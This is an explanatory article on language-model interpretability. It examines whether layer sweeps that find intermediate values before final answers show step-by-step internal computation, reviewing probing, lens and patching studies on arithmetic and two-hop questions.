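# Why intermediate values can appear before final answers in layer sweeps without step-by-step computation

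## What is a layer sweep, and why does the order of appearance seem to matter?

A layer sweep is a way to find where information first becomes readable inside a language model as it answers a question. The model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a new set of numbers for every piece of the text. Researchers try to read the information from these numbers at each layer and record the first layer where they can. On questions that take more than one step, they often find an intermediate value at an earlier layer than the final answer. Many have taken this order as a sign that the model works through the problem in steps, even when it doesn't write them down.

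Maya has 24 stickers, gets 38 more and gives away 15. How many does she have now? A written solution adds 24 and 38 to get the intermediate value, 62, then subtracts 15 to get the final answer, 47. Suppose a model has to answer without written reasoning and correctly replies 47, and a sweep of its 32 layers finds 62 at layer 18 and 47 at layer 24 (the layer numbers are only for illustration). The model seems to have added first and subtracted afterwards, but it could reach 47 without needing 62. It could subtract first (38 − 15 = 23, then 24 + 23 = 47) or treat tens and units separately (2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and 4 + 8 − 5 = 7).

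### Layers, positions and hidden states

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in some models, single digits. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Every layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, so a 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces a grid of 1,280 hidden states.

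The updates are additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total at each position as a residual stream: the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. For position i and layer ℓ,

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and m is the output of a small feedforward network (an MLP), which works on what the position already holds. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A hidden state late in the model may therefore contain remnants of the prompt, half-finished results and material with no bearing on the answer, all at the same time.

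In these models, attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. At the token 24, the model has no access to 38, so it cannot compute the sum 62 there. By the last token of the prompt, every number is available and the model must produce the start of its answer, which is why so many sweeps read that position. Layers also run in a fixed sequence, so a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote, but not the reverse. Depth is therefore a rough guide to the order of computation. It is only rough because many attention heads work in parallel within a layer, and each layer runs at every position. A value that appears at the last position at layer 18 may have formed at layer 10 over the word "more" and stayed there until attention moved it.

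### Three ways to read a hidden state

A hidden state contains several thousand numbers, so nobody can read a value from it by eye. A value is decodable if a stated method recovers it from the hidden state with a stated accuracy, whether or not the model uses it. Three methods are the most common in this literature.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's hidden states. For the sticker problem, one would collect many problems of the same form with different numbers, save the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and fit a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the right intermediate value. One would then measure the probe's accuracy on problems that weren't used to train it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used this method on chains of small equations such as A = 1 + B, B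 = 2 + 3. They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 hidden states, and tested each on 2,000 more that shared no arithmetic expression with the training set. Because a probe is flexible and trained separately from the model, it can pick up information that the model itself ignores.

The logit lens reads a model's earlier layers using a step the model already performs at its last layer, so it needs no training. That step multiplies the hidden state h by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) computed softmax(Wh) at each layer and found that GPT-2's results usually moved from nonsense through shallow guesses to something close to the final prediction. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is least accurate for the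 early layers. It also reads one token at a time. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) used four models that give each digit its own token. In such a model, the lens could at best show the 6 of 62 and the 4 of 47.

Refinements of the logit lens can produce different readings. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by the average effect that a change at that layer has on the final layer. The tuned lens instead uses a map trained for each layer to match the model's eventual output. Anthropic's researchers found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on problems with an unwritten intermediate. A tuned lens might therefore show 47 at a layer where the logit lens shows 62, even though the model is the same.

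*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses the model itself to translate one of its hidden states into text. The researcher runs the sticker problem and saves one hidden state. A second prompt contains a placeholder, for instance after a few examples of a repeated token. The researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, runs the remaining layers and reads the output. The second prompt leaves out the sticker problem, so the later layers cannot access the original numbers. But they still compute, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that this can add information that the saved state lacked. A state that held 24 and 38 but not yet their sum might in principle still produce "62".

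All three methods only observe the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which compares several lenses, notes that such decoders do not by themselves establish a causal mechanism. To establish one, a researcher has to intervene in the original computation, for example by activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state with one from another prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

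### The emergence layer

To speak of order, a sweep needs a single number for each value. Let D(v, ℓ) be the decodability of value v at layer ℓ, for one readout method at one position. D might be a probe's accuracy over many problems, or the probability that a lens gives to the right token. The emergence layer is the first layer at which D reaches a threshold t:

E(v) = min { ℓ : D(v, ℓ) ≥ t }

In the sticker example, E(62) = 18 and E(47) = 24. These values depend not only on the model but also on the readout, the position and t, all of which the experimenter chooses.

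The choice of readout can shift the layer at which a value appears by more than the gap being studied. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to read the same hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short Python programs with single-digit answers. One was a linear probe, and the other, similar to Patchscopes, moved the hidden state into a prompt without the program and let the model's remaining layers finish. On average, the probe found the correct answer 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before both methods agreed on it. This difference for a single value is larger than the six-layer gap between 62 and 47 in the sticker example. Results also vary by type of probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly on arithmetic results that logistic probes and small neural networks recovered well from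 the deeper layers.

Token position also matters, because a value may be readable at one token and not at the next. Kudo and colleagues measure something different from most sweeps. They take the best layer at each token position and look for the first position where accuracy exceeds 0.9, which shows where in the text a value becomes readable but not at which layer.

There is no agreed standard for t. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) counts a value as formed only when a probe reaches or nearly reaches 100% accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the onset of its signals at an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This threshold is so low that in 12 of 24 cases the probe at the onset layer failed to beat a baseline that used only the words of the prompt. Changing t can also widen or narrow the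 gap between the layers where two values appear.

### From order to steps

Orders like the one in the sticker example do occur. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. In the Jacobian lens rankings, 21 appeared first, 42 appeared about eight percent of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, appeared only in the final layers. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used the logit lens and found that the intermediate result was the top-ranked token at some layer in 2,799 of 4,401 short arithmetic prompts.

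Papers sometimes explicitly draw conclusions about computation from such findings. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that passes through a series of internal "thought" tokens before it answers. A probe could read the intermediate value from those tokens, and the paper takes this as support for a sequential strategy. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the sequential view, but describes what it predicts for factual questions such as "the capital of the country where this city lies". The country, known as the bridge entity, should become decodable at an earlier layer than the capital.

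The order seems to matter because a model cannot use a value that does not yet exist. If it computes 47 from 62, then 62 must exist before 47 does, so a sweep should find 62 first. The sweep does find 62 first, which seems to show that the model computed 47 from 62.

The opening claims are close to truisms. The trouble begins with the sweep, because a sweep dates the moment when a readout succeeds, and that need not be the moment when a value forms. Write F(v) for the layer at which the model forms a value and d(v) for the delay before the readout reaches its threshold, so that E(v) = F(v) + d(v). The observed gap is then

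E(47) − E(62) = [F(47) − F(62)] + [d(47) − d(62)]

Only the first bracket concerns the order of computation. If both values formed at layer 16, but 62 appeared in the readout two layers later and 47 eight layers later, the sweep would still show 62 at layer 18 and 47 at layer 24, as in the example. It is worse if the readout shows 62 when the model never formed it, because then F(62) does not exist.

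There can be a long delay between when a value is present and when a probe can read it. Merin changed a single digit in a question and compared the resulting hidden states, which showed that the digit was present at the last prompt token in all four models. Yet a probe given one prompt at a time read the digit with an accuracy of at most 0.52, even after training on 45,000 questions. If a digit copied straight from the question can be this hard to read, a computed value may well exist for many layers before a probe finds it. For the same reason, a sweep that finds 47 and no trace of 62 does not refute the sequential account.

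Then there is the final "so". That an account predicts an observation does not make the account true, since other accounts may predict the same thing. What counts is how much more probable the observation is under one than under another:

new odds = old odds × P(62 first | steps) / P(62 first | rival)

How strongly an early intermediate value supports the sequential account depends mostly on how likely rival accounts make the same order. Suppose the sequential account makes the order 95% likely. If a rival makes it 90% likely, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the sweep provides almost no evidence between them. If the rival makes it only 20% likely, the ratio is 4.75, which is real evidence for the sequential account. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary, acknowledges that the real computation might happen elsewhere while the readout passively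 reflects it, which is why the researchers went on to intervene.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe a case where the order would have been misleading. They trained small transformers to extract a digit of a number written in another base, a task that a known formula solves in stages. Using linear probes, they found the formula's intermediate values in early layers and the answer most clearly in late ones. But when they tested the path from the position that held those intermediate values to the output, they found it carried only information about which digit the prompt had asked for.

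There are four rival explanations. The model may use parallel routes, computing 47 from 24, 38 and 15 without going through 62, which forms as a by-product. The intermediate may be easier to read, so that 62 shows up in the readout before 47 even if the two formed together. The probe may compute 62 itself from traces of 24, 38 and the word "more" that the prompt leaves in the hidden state. Or the answer may form gradually, so that 47 starts building up well before layer 18 but crosses the threshold late.

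These explanations are compatible with each other and with the sequential account. A model might use 62 on one route to the answer while a second route also contributes, and it might do so only on some prompts. Even if the model does compute in steps, the size of the gap can be misleading. Of the six layers between the appearance of 62 and that of 47, two might reflect the order of computation and four a readout that is slower to pick up the answer.

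## What is the evidence that models compute intermediate values first?

The sequential account of the sticker problem claims that the model forms 62 before 47 and that it uses 62 to get 47. A layer sweep can provide evidence only about the first claim, and testing the second requires an intervention such as activation patching. The best evidence for computation in steps comes from studies that tested both claims.

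### Order in chains of arithmetic

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, ran an early layer sweep on problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, where the model had to give A immediately. The values in this example are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, and Yu calls it a five-step problem, counting the given 8 as the first step. Yu chose each value at random from 0 to 19 and then worked out the numbers to add or subtract, so A's value gives no information about C's. For each layer and step, Yu trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, using 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

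The probes found opposite results in two models. The first was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that Yu prompted to answer without working. In its later layers, the probes found the given number and the final answer, but hardly any of the intermediate values when a problem had more than one. The second was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to solve problems with fewer and fewer written steps until it needed none. Here the intermediate values appeared in order, each starting to appear just after the one before it. They appeared later on longer problems. The second value began to appear at layer 20 of 32 on three-step problems and at layer 23 on four-step problems. On five-step problems, the last two values had not appeared by the final layer.

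The Mistral model's accuracy fell as its chain of intermediate values broke down, from 78.2% on three-step problems to 31.9% on four-step ones and 4.8% on five-step ones, which is no better than guessing. When Yu reversed the equations so that the given number came last, accuracy on three-step problems dropped to 13.7%, and the probes could read only the given number. The model therefore tends to be right when the intermediate values are present and wrong when they are absent. This is better evidence for the sequential account than the order in which the values appear, but it is still a correlation. If a model cannot process a problem correctly, that alone may prevent it from forming either the intermediate value or the answer.

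The probes are not enough to support Yu's interpretation of the Qwen result, that a prompted model may rely on experience instead of working in steps. They had only about 80 training examples for each of the 20 values, while each hidden state contained several thousand numbers. Merin's far larger training set was still not enough for a probe to read a digit copied from the question. However, the same small training set did reveal the chain in Mistral. Qwen, with no visible chain, also did much better than Mistral on the task, solving 65.2% of five-step problems.

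Kudo and colleagues mostly studied written solutions, but in one condition Qwen2.5-7B had to answer problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 directly, and it got 77.8% of them right. At the prompt tokens, the best probe for the intermediate value B was more accurate than the best probe for the final answer A (69.1% versus 40.8%). At the output tokens, the two were about equally accurate (79.2% for B and 80.7% for A). Neither value reached the study's threshold of 90%, so that criterion does not show which came first. With a threshold of 65%, B would first reach it in the prompt and A in the output. With a threshold of 75%, both would first reach it in the output.

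When the worked examples in the prompt showed written steps, the best probes before the output began reached only 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A, with the same model and the same type of problem. The second figure is probably what a probe scores by always predicting the most common digit, since five of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested scored exactly 17.8%. Qwen apparently does more of the arithmetic while reading the problem if the examples call for a direct answer, and it gets further with B than with A. This fits the sequential account, but it also fits the fact that B depends on two numbers and A on three.

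The evidence is clearer in a larger model. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Their prompts assign numbers to some nonsense names, define other names in terms of these, and include a few that are irrelevant to the question. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29, so the chain of values is 50, 100, 79, 158, 129. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position, where the model had to reply immediately, and averaged the readout over 500 problems. The values appeared in order, with the first ones in earlier layers and the answer in later layers.

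This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the logit lens has no trained parts that could have learned the arithmetic. The readout also did more than repeat numbers from the prompt. One version of the task put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. In that version, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the five top-ranked numbers in 94.8% of the problems the model solved, while the given value (50) was among them in only 21.9%. When Brauer and colleagues scored the readouts against the values from other problems as a control, the figure for the middle value fell to 1.3%.

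The only evidence for the depth order is the lens readout, averaged over 500 problems. Such an average can show a clear sequence even if few individual problems do. DeepSeek V3 also solved only 31.1% of these problems without filler. The order was much less clear on another task, adding the atomic numbers of two chemical elements. In the problems that the model solved without filler, the lens readout at the answer position was strongest for the sum and weak for the two atomic numbers.

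It is unclear why the chain of intermediate values shows up in DeepSeek V3 but not in the Qwen model Yu tested. The difference could come from the models, the readouts, or the problems. Yu's chains contain only addition and subtraction, so a model can add up the numbers in any order. Brauer and colleagues' chains also double or triple values along the way, which makes the intermediate values harder to avoid.

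### Newer lenses and a looped model

The Jacobian lens should suit this question better than older readouts because it measures what a hidden state disposes the model to say at any later point, not only in the next word. In the sweep of (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, it showed 21 and 42 before 49. However, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, so a value could form there without appearing in the readouts.

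A more basic problem is that lens readouts favour the order that the sequential account predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that Jacobian lens readouts in later layers collapse towards the model's output. The logit lens does the same by construction, since its readout at the last layer is the output. If a model correctly answers 49, both lenses must end on 49, so any intermediate value that appears must do so before the final layers. The answer could in principle appear even earlier. The sweep of (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 is informative mostly because 21 and 42 appeared at all, when neither is in the prompt or the output.

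Brauer and colleagues checked whether the choice of lens matters. They used each lens to read both numbers and their sum in 244 atomic-number addition problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved after ten dots of filler. For each value, the two lenses were most accurate at the same layer and token position, and their accuracies differed by at most two percentage points. This suggests that the choice of lens made little difference, but both lenses use the model's own output matrix, so they could miss the same information.

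Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the model's "J-space", which they defined as the hidden states that a small number of lens directions can express. The model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the content the lens picks up helps the model solve multi-step problems. The experiment doesn't establish that 49 depends on 42, because the suppression removes many concepts at once.

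The looped model Huginn-3.5B sends each hidden state through the same four blocks repeatedly, so it could in principle do one calculation per pass. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this on small problems such as 2 * 3 + 1, where the intermediate value is 6 and the answer is 7. They used 16 passes and tracked how highly each value ranked among all possible tokens after each pass. Both values climbed within the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked higher, whereas in a model that works in steps, the intermediate value should climb first.

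This is the clearest negative result among the sweeps, but it rests on only 67 problems. Huginn solved 19% of the 2,000 problems, and Lu and colleagues kept only the solved ones in which the intermediate value and the answer were different single digits. They used the word "the" as a comparison rather than another digit, so the early climb may show only that the model was predicting a digit. However, that would not explain why the answer ranked higher than the intermediate value. In most examples the two values also swapped ranks at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues suggest this might reflect a re-evaluation of the answer based on the intermediate value, but they did not test it.

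The readouts from Huginn were also unstable. At the fourth block, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships", while the model's own closing blocks turned the same hidden state into digits. Lu and colleagues therefore do not rule out hidden steps, but they did find an indirect sign against them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, going from 4 to 32 passes raised accuracy only from 3.11% to 4.93%, and further passes did not help. With written steps, Huginn reached at least 24.87%. If each extra pass gave the model one more step of working, accuracy would probably have risen more.

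### Transplants between arithmetic prompts

Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 uses the values that the lens shows by moving them from one prompt to another. Each layer of a transformer stores a record of every token, called the KV cache, that later tokens can attend to. The researchers ran two similar problems with filler, a donor and a target. They then replaced the target's record of the filler tokens with the donor's at every layer, but kept the target's own question.

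They measured the rank of the donor's answer among the target's possible next tokens, where a rank of 1 means the model gives that answer. In the problems with atomic numbers, the donor and target shared one of the two elements, so only the other element's number differed.

| What differed between donor and target | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer, before and after | Target gave donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
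| One recalled fact, such as an age at death | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| Middle value in a system of equations | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| First of two atomic numbers | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| Second of two atomic numbers | 436 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

The donor's answer moved up a long way in every case, but the target rarely gave it. In the systems of equations, the transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7% of pairs, and most of the new answers were not the donor's. So the filler positions affect the answer and carry information specific to the problem, but they don't determine the answer alone. The target could still use its own question, which may be one reason so few answers switched to the donor's.

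With the atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from the positions where the lens had found the values. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions, and the lens often read the first number at 12 of them. Transplanting only these 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens detected.

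It is less clear whether the model uses the intermediate value or a finished answer. Suppose the donor problem is tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) and the target problem is iron plus carbon (26 + 6 = 32). If the model now answers 80 on the target problem, it may have added the transplanted 74 to the target's 6, or it may have received a finished 80 already computed for the donor problem. Using tungsten plus neon (74 + 10 = 84) as the donor would separate these possibilities, because the model would answer 80 if it reused the 74 and 84 if it received the finished sum. The pairs in the study differed only in the value of interest, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two. This is a real concern for the systems of equations, where the lens found the final answer among the top five numbers at the filler positions in 65.0% of solved problems.

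The transplants also don't test the order across layers when there is no filler. They moved all layers of a position together, and only at filler positions. When a model answers immediately, it has no such positions, so the only evidence that it computes intermediate values first is the order in which values appear across layers in the lens readings at the answer token.

The patching experiments of Kudo and colleagues have a similar gap. They patched Qwen2.5-7B only while it wrote out its solution, so they have only the probe results for when it answered directly. They swapped hidden states between problems, one equation and four layers at a time. Swaps within the written steps often changed the final answer, while swaps within the original problem had little effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in A = 1 + 5, the "B = 5" it had just written mattered most, so the model was computing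 in steps, but it wrote those steps out.

### Two-hop questions

Factual questions allow a cleaner test than arithmetic, because a model cannot reach the answer by rearranging a sum. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They read the hidden states with Patchscopes and found the bridge entity in early layers, while the model resolved the second hop, from Lennon to Ono, only in later ones. Liu and colleagues have since disputed that this order holds in general. Because the second hop starts late, Biran and colleagues predicted that if the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact that his wife was Yoko Ono, and the model will fail even though it has learned both facts.

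They tested this with a method they call back-patching, in which they took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same model on the same question, and let the model run on from there. For up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

Back-patching provides evidence beyond the order in which values appear, because it changes the computation and gets the result that the sequential account predicts. But the 66% figure is a best case, since it counts a question as a success if any combination of source and target layer works, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. The patch also moves the whole hidden state, which may include a partly formed answer, and gives all of it more layers to develop. Back-patching therefore shows that more layers would often have helped the model, but not that they were needed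 to look up a fact about Lennon.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of layer order. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They also trained it on two million of the 16 million possible four-hop questions, which ask, for example, for the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of someone's instructor. The model then answered new four-hop questions with 100% accuracy. The researchers could use linear probes to identify all four people in the chain only at the last token of the prompt, so they intervened there.

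Yao and colleagues' intervention changes one link of the chain at a time. Say the chain runs from Jennifer through Robert to William and on to two more people. For the first link, they chose a second question whose chain passes through Maria instead of Robert, then reaches William and continues identically. They copied the last token's hidden state from this second question into the first, at a single layer. If the model has computed only Robert so far, the swap replaces him with Maria, and the next relation will lead to the wrong person. If the model has already computed William, the swap should do no harm, because William is in both hidden states.

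Averaged over 3,000 questions, changing the first link lowered the probability of the right answer most at layer 1 and had little effect in higher layers. Changing the second link mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth links mattered at still deeper layers. A model that looks up one person after another should show this pattern. Swapping the first link in a higher layer also inserts a foreign hidden state but does little harm, which rules out the common objection to patching that any foreign hidden state will disrupt a model. However, Yao and colleagues measured only how much probability the right answer lost, not whether the model switched to the person that the altered chain implies.

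They also proved that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops. For a model with L layers, H attention heads, d hidden units and p bits of precision, and for some sets of relations, a chain of k hops requires

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

provided that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in question. The idea of the proof is that the model reads the relations before it reads the name, and the attention heads can carry only so many bits from one part to the other. The theorem does little to explain the experiment, though. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and 768 hidden units, so at 16-bit precision the bound demands one layer for every 1.2 million hops or so. A single layer would satisfy it for a four-hop question. The layer-by-layer lookup is thus something that this model learned, and the theorem does not show that it had to.

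The training was also unusual. When trained on 20,000 four-hop questions, a hundredth of the final number, the model got just 2.0% of new ones right. Extensive practice on one type of question seems to have made the stepwise method worth learning, and few pretrained models will have had that much practice on any particular chain of facts. Yao and colleagues reduced the number of four-hop questions needed to 100,000 by teaching two-hop and three-hop questions first. The model then learned the lookups in the same order, with the first hop in shallow layers and later hops in the layers above.

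Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar approach with an eight-layer model and two-hop questions, each made up of a starting entity and two relations. The logit lens showed strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, at the token of the first relation. After that layer, the answer began to rise at the token of the second relation. The hidden state at the first relation cannot contain a finished answer, because the model has not yet processed the second relation at that point.

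The researchers then replaced that hidden state at layer 5 with one from a different fact about the same bridge entity. For example, if a question had included "the performer of Imagine", the new hidden state could have come from "the husband of Yoko Ono", which also refers to Lennon. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, in case the model had already stored the right answer there. A correct answer after both changes must draw on the transplanted entity. The model mostly failed this test early in training but passed it more often later, as its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced the entity with random noise. These results are evidence that this model computes the intermediate value first and then uses it, and the design avoids the problem with the arithmetic transplants.

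The same model could also form an intermediate value without using it. Some facts in its training data had appeared only on their own, not in two-hop questions. When the second hop needed such a fact, the model consistently failed, even after long training, although it had learned the fact and its lower layers had formed the correct bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers, which had learned to pass on the answers to single facts but not to look up those facts from a bridge entity. When they made the upper and lower halves of the model share parameters, so that the second hop could use the layers that had learned the first, the model answered these questions too. Without that change, a sweep would have found the bridge entity at layer 5 even in questions where the model did not use it.

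## Can a model reach the answer by routes that skip the intermediate?

Sums and differences allow many parallel routes to the answer. In the sticker problem, for instance, a model could subtract 15 from 24 and add the resulting 9 to 38. That is still a step-by-step calculation, but its intermediate value is 9, so a sweep for 62 would miss it.

### Two partial answers that fix 47

A model could also reach 47 without computing the running total, 62. One group of neurons could estimate that the answer lies between 42 and 51. A second group could use only the last digits, where 4 + 8 − 5 gives 7. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 7, and in this range that number is 47.

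It may seem that the size estimate must pass through a rough version of 62, such as "about 60". It need not, because a neuron in a transformer's MLP adds up all its inputs in a single operation. If the hidden state records the approximate size of each number, a neuron's activation could be

activation = σ(24 + 38 − 15 − θ)

where θ is a threshold and σ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. All three numbers enter at once, and several such neurons with different thresholds can mark out a range.

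The last digit is harder because it wraps around to 0 after 9. A memorised table for three digits needs 1,000 entries, while a table for two digits needs only 100. A model that combines the digits two at a time might first get 2 from 4 + 8 and then 7 from 2 − 5, wrapping around below 0. It would then represent the last digit of 62 but never the full number.

### What models do with a single operation

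Most of the evidence that language models combine partial answers comes from problems with two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models on prompts such as 226 − 68 =. They first patched each attention head and MLP with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17 =, to find which ones affect the answer.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance. A linear probe could read the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

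Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. Many respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others fire when the first number is even, when a digit has a certain value or when the two numbers are identical. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. A match required an overlap of only about 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that fit the pattern.

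The researchers call this mechanism a bag of heuristics, because no single neuron computes the answer and the neurons do not form an ordered procedure. Each one slightly raises the scores of certain numbers. Leaving out the contributions of other components, the score of a candidate answer r is

score(r) = Σₙ hₙ · vₙ(r)

where hₙ is how strongly neuron n fires on the prompt and vₙ(r) is how much it favours r. On 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 favours 158 along with its neighbours, while a neuron for even results would favour 158 along with every other even number. Only the correct answer fits all the patterns, so it ends up with the highest score.

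Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. When they disabled all neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they predicted which neurons the model would depend on for a prompt, using only the prompt's numbers and correct answer. Disabling those neurons lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from patterns that did not apply. This is good evidence that the patterns describe what the neurons contribute, not just when they fire.

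Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, summarise Claude 3.5 Haiku's method as also dividing up the work, with one pathway for the rough size of the result and another for its last digit. On 36 + 59, the first pathway estimates a sum near 92. The second looks up 6 + 9 in a memorised table of one-digit sums and gets a last digit of 5. Combining the two pathways gives 95. Suppressing the model's representation of "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91, so this description of the pathways is incomplete.

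Baeumel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the model instead divides the work by digit. In Llama 3 8B, they found groups of neurons that each respond to one column of a three-digit sum. They then copied one group's activity from one problem into another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In sums without carries, the model gave the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

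Carrying also seems to happen outside the digit groups. When the copied units came from 7 + 5, the most favoured mixture was 572, without the carry that would have made it 582. For addition, the groups include about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer on average, so they are far less selective than the 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues identified.

These findings may describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that favours even results responds to the units digit, and one that favours results from 900 to 999 responds to the hundreds digit. In what they describe as a small, qualitative analysis of the top neurons in each group, Baeumel and colleagues found the first kind in the units group and the second in the hundreds group. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more orderly mechanism, in which models represent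 numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it, much as one adds hours on a clock.

The same neurons also work in more than one format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models identical calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems, and found a compact set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the success into the failure, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that these neurons can produce the answer in each format, although the copied activity may already have contained the right answer, since the two prompts used the same numbers.

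### From one operation to two

A prompt such as 226 − 68 = has no intermediate value. The experiments on single operations therefore show that a model can combine partial answers into a final answer, but not that it handles 24 + 38 − 15 this way. The evidence for that inference is mixed.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a description of sums with more than two numbers that needs no running total. It defines the raw sum of a column as the total of all the digits in it, and assumes that a model tracks this raw sum and the carry from the column to its right. If rₖ is the raw sum of column k and cₖ is the carry, the digit to write is

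sₖ = (rₖ + cₖ) mod 10

The same idea extends to the subtraction in the sticker problem. Computing 62 involves a carry because 4 + 8 is 12, but with the subtraction included, the units column comes to 7 and carries nothing. A model that worked this way would not need the carry that makes the tens digit of 62 a 6.

However, a model that handles one operation well may fail at two. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that GPT-NeoX-20B performed well with two numbers but solved at most 12% of problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. They used the logit lens to check for the three numbers at the last position, directly after each attention step. In 62% of the problems, at most one of the three became the top-ranked token at any step. This suggests that too little of the input reached the position where the model had to answer, although a number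 can be present without ranking first. GPT-NeoX-20B dates from 2022, and newer models do much better, but its failure shows that a mechanism for combining two numbers does not automatically work for three.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found no neurons devoted to the units digit when the model was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum. If the same holds for the sticker problem, a sweep at the last prompt token would compare only tens digits, and the model might not yet have computed either 62 or 47 in full.

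### Models that chain the numbers

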